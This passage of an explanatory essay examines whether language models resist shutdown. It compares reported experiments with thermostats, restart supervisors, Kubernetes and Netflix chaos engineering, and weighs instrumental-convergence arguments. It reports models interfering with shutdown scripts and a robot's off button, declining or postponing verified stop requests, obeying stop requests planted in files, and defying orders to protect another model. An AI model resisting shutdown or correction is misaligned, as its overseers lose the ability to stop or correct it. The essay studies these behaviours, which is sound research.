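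Thorstad warns against drawing large conclusions from the study. It used a single task with no potential for serious harm, and once the models were instructed to comply, most of the resistance came from one model out of 13. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophes from these rates, but the behaviour was still real in the setting where Palisade found it.

### Experiments in 2026

In February 2026, Palisade Research moved the test to a physical robot. A language model controlled a robot dog on patrol, and a person pressed a red button that would shut the dog down at its next action. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that the model sometimes interfered with the shutdown after the button press came into the camera's view, in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the behaviour but didn't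 eliminate it in simulation.

The largest test so far used ordinary programming work rather than special scenarios. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of models doing this work and recorded how a model responded. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the task had been cancelled. Each model could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from its authorised operator. The study covered seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six requests and ten positions for inserting them, which made 63,000 tests in all.

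The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any of the three. Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model that anybody can download, reached 11.7% on the second set.

Without the signature check, the rates on that second set rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Fable 5. Much of this could be reasonable caution, because a stop request may be forged, and a model that obeys every such request is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid false requests in the files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

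Suspicion does not explain every refusal. In the recordings of real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. In one test, the model Kimi K3 confirmed a request and then asked to postpone the shutdown, saying its finished repair was "complete and unsubmitted".

These rates are far below Palisade's, but the two studies measured different things. The models in Palisade's study could interfere with the mechanism that would stop them. In *ShutdownMod* the models could only reply or propose further work, and the researchers carried out none of the proposed commands. *ShutdownMod* would count an agent as fully compliant even if it prevented anyone from asking it to stop. Language models acting as outside judges also rated most of the tests as probable evaluations, so the tested models may have behaved differently than in ordinary use.

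### A sensed error or a predicted shutdown?

The heating loop responds to an error that already exists. A language model that interferes with a shutdown script is responding to a sentence about a future event, so its behaviour is closer to feedforward control, like that of a heater with an outdoor thermometer. If somebody cut the power without warning, the model would have nothing to respond to and would stop, as the heating controller does.

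A model that predicts its own shutdown might act either to keep itself running or to finish a task that the shutdown would leave unfinished. In the second case there is an error, which is the gap between the answers the user asked for and those the model has submitted. The shutdown announcement matters because it implies that this gap will remain.

Most of the evidence favours the explanation that models resist shutdown because their task is unfinished. In Google DeepMind's control condition, all three models accepted a shutdown that came after they had submitted their answers. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, the request announcing that the task was cancelled, which left nothing to finish, produced the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three settings. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* also quotes Palisade as saying that models often report disabling the shutdown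 in order to complete their tasks. Such reports may not describe the actual cause, so the experiments that changed the task are better evidence.

One result seems to favour the other reason. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) reports that Palisade's models resisted more often when told they would never run again. But a model that will never run again also can't resume its task later, so the added sentence threatens the task as well as the model. Google DeepMind's warning about a replacement had no such effect, though the instructions in that experiment had already specified whether the task or the shutdown took priority.

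A University of California study is harder to fit to this explanation. Researchers tested seven models in situations where following an order would shut down another model. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) reports that models defied the order to protect the other model. The shutdown was the task here, so a tendency to finish tasks would have favoured carrying it out. A model that behaves this way acts as a supervisory loop for the other model, and can register the other's shutdown because it keeps running itself.

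The Sarsa robot that switched to route B responds only to a stored number that past interruptions lowered, not to a sensed error or a prediction.

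## How can one test for resistance to shutdown, and is it self-preservation?

If someone switches off the heating and it comes back on, it may have been restarted by a supervisory device, a resident, or a timer that was about to start it anyway. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979), a series for computer hobbyists, describes an experiment that can distinguish between such explanations.

### The test for the controlled variable

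William Powers wanted to find out what people and animals control, which is often hard to tell from their movements. His test for the controlled variable starts with a guess about the variable. Slightly condensed, it goes like this:

1. Push the variable in different directions and by different amounts.
2. Predict how far each push would move it if nothing opposed the push.
3. Measure how far it actually moves. If it moves as predicted, no loop is controlling it.
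4. If it moves much less, look for the cause, and check that the opposition varies with the push.
5. Find a sensor that could be measuring the variable, and block it. If the opposition continues, it was the wrong sensor. If the opposition stops, the variable is a controlled variable.

The heated room passes this test. The open window cools it by 0.5 K instead of the predicted 5 K. If the experimenter freezes the thermometer's reading at 20 °C, the window cools the room by the full 5 K.

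Powers illustrates the test with a statue that stays upright when somebody pushes it. Motors tilt its base against every push, and their wires lead to a black box. The experimenter covers a nearby photocell, but this turns on the floodlights and the statue still resists. When the experimenter disconnects four strain gauges in the base, the next push tilts the statue. A groundskeeper then arrests the experimenter. Powers suggests that the groundskeeper may be another control system for the statue, one that had nothing to correct until the first stopped working.

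The pushes are necessary because a well-controlled variable is hard to identify from ordinary records. In another of Powers's experiments, a person used a handle to hold one of three cursors still while a computer pushed each of them slowly from side to side. The handle's position typically had a correlation of only 0.1 with that cursor's position, but 0.995 with the computer's pushes, which the person could not see. A researcher who looked only at the correlation between handle and cursor would have dismissed the cursor as irrelevant. Uptime records are misleading in a similar way, since a controller may have run all month because a very good supervisor kept it running or because nobody tried to stop it.

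### Four ways to stop the heating

To test for resistance to shutdown, the experimenter treats the controller's running as the variable and a stop as the push. If nothing opposes the stop, the controller stays off. If the room has the supervisory device described earlier, the device restarts the controller after 30 seconds without a heartbeat.

To block this device's sensor, the experimenter has to fake the heartbeat, for example with a small transmitter that sends the usual signal every 10 seconds. Cutting the heartbeat wire would not work, because the device would register a missing heartbeat and restart a healthy controller.

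| What the experimenter does | The device's error | Expected result | Room after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the controller | 1, within 30 seconds | The device restarts it within a minute | 20 °C |
| Stops the controller and fakes its heartbeat | 0 | The controller stays off | 14 °C |
| Changes the device's desired state to "off" | −1, then 0 | The device stops the controller and keeps it off | 14 °C |
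| Stops the device, then the controller | None, because the device is off | The controller stays off | 14 °C |

If the controller returns after a plain stop but not when the experimenter stops it and fakes its heartbeat, the restart depends on the heartbeat. If it returns in both cases, the cause could be another sensor, a resident or a timer. If it returns after the experimenter has stopped both loops, something else in the room is restarting it.

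Changing the desired state shows whether the device opposes every stop or only those that conflict with its setting. A spinal reflex such as the knee jerk similarly resists any disturbance to the quantity it senses. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) proposes that the brain uses the muscles by changing the reflex's reference signal rather than turning the reflex off, and the reflex then helps to produce the movement. Setting the device's desired state to "off" works in the same way. To confirm this, the experimenter can start the controller by hand, and the device should stop it again.

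A single restart could be a coincidence. If residents turn the heating back on at random, on average an hour after it stops, they will do so within the first minute 1.7% of the time. Three such restarts in a row would happen by chance about once in 220,000 attempts, so a few repetitions are enough to make coincidence very unlikely.

A controller that stays off is harder to interpret. Kubernetes waits more than five minutes before it replaces programs on a computer that has stopped responding, so an experimenter who stopped watching after two minutes would wrongly conclude that nothing opposed the stop. Stopping a service too often can also mislead, because systemd no longer restarts it after a set number of starts. The room's device would not respond to a 10-second pause.

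### Stopping servers at random

Netflix has run experiments of this kind on its own streaming service for years. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers while customers are using them. Netflix (2011) compares this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday to check that the spare is inflated and that you remember how to fit it.

According to Netflix's Ariel Tseitlin in ACM Queue, Chaos Monkey checks every hour which services are running and terminates servers chosen at random. A team can change the odds that its servers are chosen, or opt out. Chaos Monkey runs only during working hours, when engineers can respond. Netflix's engineers call the general practice chaos engineering, which *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes as a form of experiment with a hypothesis and a control group.

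*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) includes an example experiment on the bookmarks service, which stores the point where a viewer stopped watching. The platform makes all requests to the service fail for a random 1% of users and assigns another 1% to a control group. It gives each group its own small copy of the servers that call the service, two servers each in a system of 180. Then it compares how many videos the two groups manage to start. If customers are suffering too much, it stops the experiment.

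The hypothesis is that both groups will start videos at about the same rate. Even if they do, nothing has restored the bookmarks service. Viewers in the experimental group can start their videos from the beginning, which Netflix calls a fallback. The controlled quantity, the rate of video starts, recovers because the fallback substitutes for the service, like the temperature in the room with a second heater. An experiment on resistance to shutdown would have to measure whether the service itself came back.

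#### What happened in real outages

In September 2014 Amazon, which rents servers to Netflix, had to reboot about 10% of them worldwide to fix a security flaw. According to InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* (2014), the reboot affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of them did not come back online. Netflix's software detected and replaced all 22 with minimal human help, and the service had no downtime. Each replacement could copy its data from other servers because the database keeps three copies of everything.

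This was restoration, and Netflix had prepared for it through deliberate terminations. Its engineers had started using Chaos Monkey on the database a year earlier and had built the replacement software for that purpose. They had also once taken down 33% of their machines together, but a Netflix manager told InfoQ that they had never tested losing 10% one by one over several days.

A year later, several large companies lost hours of operation in an Amazon outage, while Netflix lost only a few minutes. *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* (Cameron, 2018) credits the testing tools. They probably helped, but Netflix also had servers in several regions, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

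#### What these experiments leave out

Chaos Monkey performs only the plain stop. It normally leaves the supervisor running and the desired state unchanged.

The closest thing to a faked heartbeat is Latency Monkey, which delays a server's replies so that it seems half healthy. Tseitlin writes in ACM Queue that servers that still run, but badly, are harder to detect than dead ones, which are easy to replace. As for the desired state, in 2017 Basiri and colleagues listed changes to the settings of running programs among the inputs they could imagine using, but their experiments had so far concentrated on hardware and software failures.

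Large failures that stop a loop together with its supervisors are the hardest to test. Netflix can't switch off an entire Amazon region, so its engineers redirect users from one region to others as if it had failed. The 2019 platform also blocks new experiments while engineers are moving users out of a region with a real problem. This is sensible, but it means the platform never tests how the supervisors handle another stop during such a move.

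Other organisations' tests have similar gaps. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,275 public code repositories that use chaos engineering tools. Of the 2,410 faults in them, 45% were network faults, 30% were terminations, and only 2.6% were faults inside an application. The repositories show what people set out to test, but not the results. Uber's system, described in *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026), injects faults only into test requests to protect customers, so it can't break the underlying infrastructure or outside services such as payment processors.

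### Does an agent have a reason to avoid being stopped?

A system that replaces its lost servers looks from outside as if it were preserving itself. AI safety researchers have an argument for expecting machines to preserve themselves, which goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. An agent is usually more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped, whatever the goal is. For the same reason, it would try to acquire money and other resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones.

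The argument can be written as a comparison. An agent that cares only about its goal has a reason to prevent a stop if

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{running}) - P(\text{goal} \mid \text{stopped}) > c$$

where *c* is the cost of preventing the stop, expressed as a loss of probability. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C tonight. It will succeed with a probability of 95% if it runs and 5% if somebody stops it, so preventing the stop is worth almost any cost. But if somebody has lit the 2,000 W stove and will keep it burning, the probability is 95% either way, and the agent has no reason to prevent anything.

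#### Thorstad's doubts

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some things are useful for many goals, but denies that agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI agent might similarly value obedience to its operator. In the comparison above, violating that value would add to *c*.

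Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove a stronger result, using a model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. In a simplified version, the agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and choose one of three other states to stay in. If the four final states have different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six, so in the other 18 a patient agent stays on. The general theorem is that, for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the option that leaves more states within reach as favour the alternative.

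One of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, the outcome that worries the theorem's users. This objection matters less here because the subject is shutdown itself.

Another objection is that the same counting leads to odd results. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With nine states in Dreamland and three in the room, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 75% of the assignments. So either designers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or agents would treat all the Dreamland states as roughly equivalent, in which case counting states doesn't predict what agents do.

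Finally, rearranging an agent's rewards on paper doesn't show that the agent could easily have had the rearranged rewards. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values describes a person who prefers robbery, but it isn't just luck that Thorstad is not that person. An agent's values depend on how it learned, and the theorem doesn't account for learning.

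The last two objections are strong reasons not to use the theorem to estimate how often trained systems will avoid shutdown. They do not affect the simple comparison, which applies to any agent that has an unfinished goal, can predict a stop, and has no other values that outweigh the gain from avoiding it.

#### Are agents made of feedback loops exempt?

*The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of essays on psychology, treats the brain as a collection of feedback loops and claims that instrumental convergence is no problem for such agents. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, disputes this with the example of Joe, an imaginary startup founder. A mob boss credibly threatens to murder Joe's children in ten years. Joe will try to make money for security staff, befriend the police chief and stay alive until then. He will also avoid LSD and Buddhist enlightenment if he thinks they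 would make him care less about the outcome.

Joe's brain contains many feedback loops, such as those for hunger and body temperature, and they do not prevent any of this. Finding feedback loops in a system therefore doesn't rule out self-preservation. The example doesn't show that a thermostat would behave like Joe, however, because Joe also makes plans about the distant future.

### Self-maintenance without reasons

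Self-maintenance can also be explained without goals. Anything that outlasts its own parts needs a supply of energy and materials, a record of how the parts fit together, and something to make repairs. Whatever does the repairs wears out too, so something has to shelter it, mend it or replace it. One version of this argument uses constructor theory, a contested proposal by the physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto to describe physics in terms of which transformations are possible.

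On this view, a bacterium, an ecosystem and a planning AI can all maintain themselves, preserve a record and take in resources, so finding these features in a system is no evidence that it reasons about its survival.

Selection can produce the same pattern. Netflix describes a program called Conformity Monkey that finds servers outside any auto-scaling group (a group whose lost servers are automatically replaced) and shuts them down so that their owners can relaunch them properly. After enough rounds, nearly every remaining server would be replaced if it stopped, although no server has a goal.

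But this explanation does not specify where the repairs come from. A heating controller can last for decades because its owner calls a technician. An AI service also has all the listed features if one counts the company that runs it, whose engineers do much of the maintenance. This does not imply that either the controller or the AI model does anything when somebody switches it off.

The two explanations are compatible. The structural one implies that a system can have all the features of self-maintenance without reasoning, and instrumental convergence implies that a capable planner has a reason to add to them.

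### What a restarting device lacks

The device in the heated room shares the basic pattern of self-preservation because a stop triggers activity that reverses the stop. But the device does not find new means when the usual one fails, act before the stop, or represent why the controller should run.

Each of these suggests an experiment. Suppose a planning program takes over the device's job, with either a warm room or the running of the controller as its final goal. The three supervisors should behave differently:

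| Supervisor | The restart command no longer works | Somebody announces a stop an hour ahead | The stove will keep the room at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting device | Repeats the command | Does nothing until the heartbeats stop | Restarts the controller |
| Planner whose goal is a warm room | Looks for another way to heat the room | Prepares for the stop or tries to prevent it | Leaves the controller off |
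| Planner whose goal is a running controller | Looks for another way to restart it | Tries to prevent the stop | Restarts the controller |

The stove example distinguishes a planner that keeps itself running to reach another goal from one whose goal is to keep running. The language models that accepted a shutdown after submitting their answers behaved like the planner whose goal is a warm room.

Simple machines can pass some of these tests. Ashby's homeostat tried new settings when the old ones failed, and Grey Walter's tortoises were meant to look for their charger before the battery ran out. An engineer could give the restarting device a spare relay and a rule for announced stops. It would then work around one broken relay but not two. To tell a device that plans from one that follows a longer list of rules, the experimenter has to use obstacles the designers did not prepare it for.

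The device also restarts a loop other than itself. A planner without a supervisor could preserve itself only by acting before it is stopped, so stopping it without warning would not distinguish it from a thermostat.

### What would count as evidence?

If an agent resists shutdown because of its goal, the resistance should disappear when the goal is complete or when stopping no longer matters, and it should take new forms when the old ones fail. If the cause is structural, a tester would look for the part that restarts the system and expect the resistance to end when that part is removed, whatever the system's goal.

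Behaviour alone can be ambiguous, even in well-designed experiments. Byrnes gives the hypothetical example of people who lack iodine and prefer iodized salt. They might have an innate feedback loop for iodine, or they might have learned over the years that this taste makes them feel better. Byrnes would be convinced by a detailed account of the mechanism, and thinks research on certain hunger neurons in the hypothalamus provides one. An empty stomach releases a hormone that excites these neurons, and fat cells release one that inhibits them. For a program that restarts, the equivalent would be to trace the signal from the stop to the restart, as the experiment with the faked heartbeat begins to do.

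#### When no component represents the whole

Separate control loops can together look like a planner. In Kubernetes, one loop restores a deleted Pod, another restores a deleted ReplicaSet, and Argo CD restores a deleted Deployment if self-heal is on. Each controller only compares a record of the desired state with what exists, and none represents the survival of the program as a whole. But to an observer who sees only that the program keeps coming back, the cluster seems to find a new method each time the old one fails.

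Removing the loops one at a time would show the difference. Without Argo CD, a deleted Deployment stays deleted, and the other controllers don't compensate. A planner that lost one method would use its remaining methods differently. Under the structural view, the cluster would still count as maintaining the program, since that view requires no representation of the whole. Under instrumental convergence, it would count only if its behaviour changed depending on how a stop would affect some goal.

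One could object that no single neuron in Joe's brain represents his survival either. Inspecting the components one by one is indeed not enough, because a representation can be spread over many parts. But the cluster and the brain differ in how they respond as a whole. If Joe's money runs out, he can turn to the police chief, although nobody built that response into him in advance. If somebody removes the Deployment's definition from both Git and the cluster, no part of the cluster looks for another copy.
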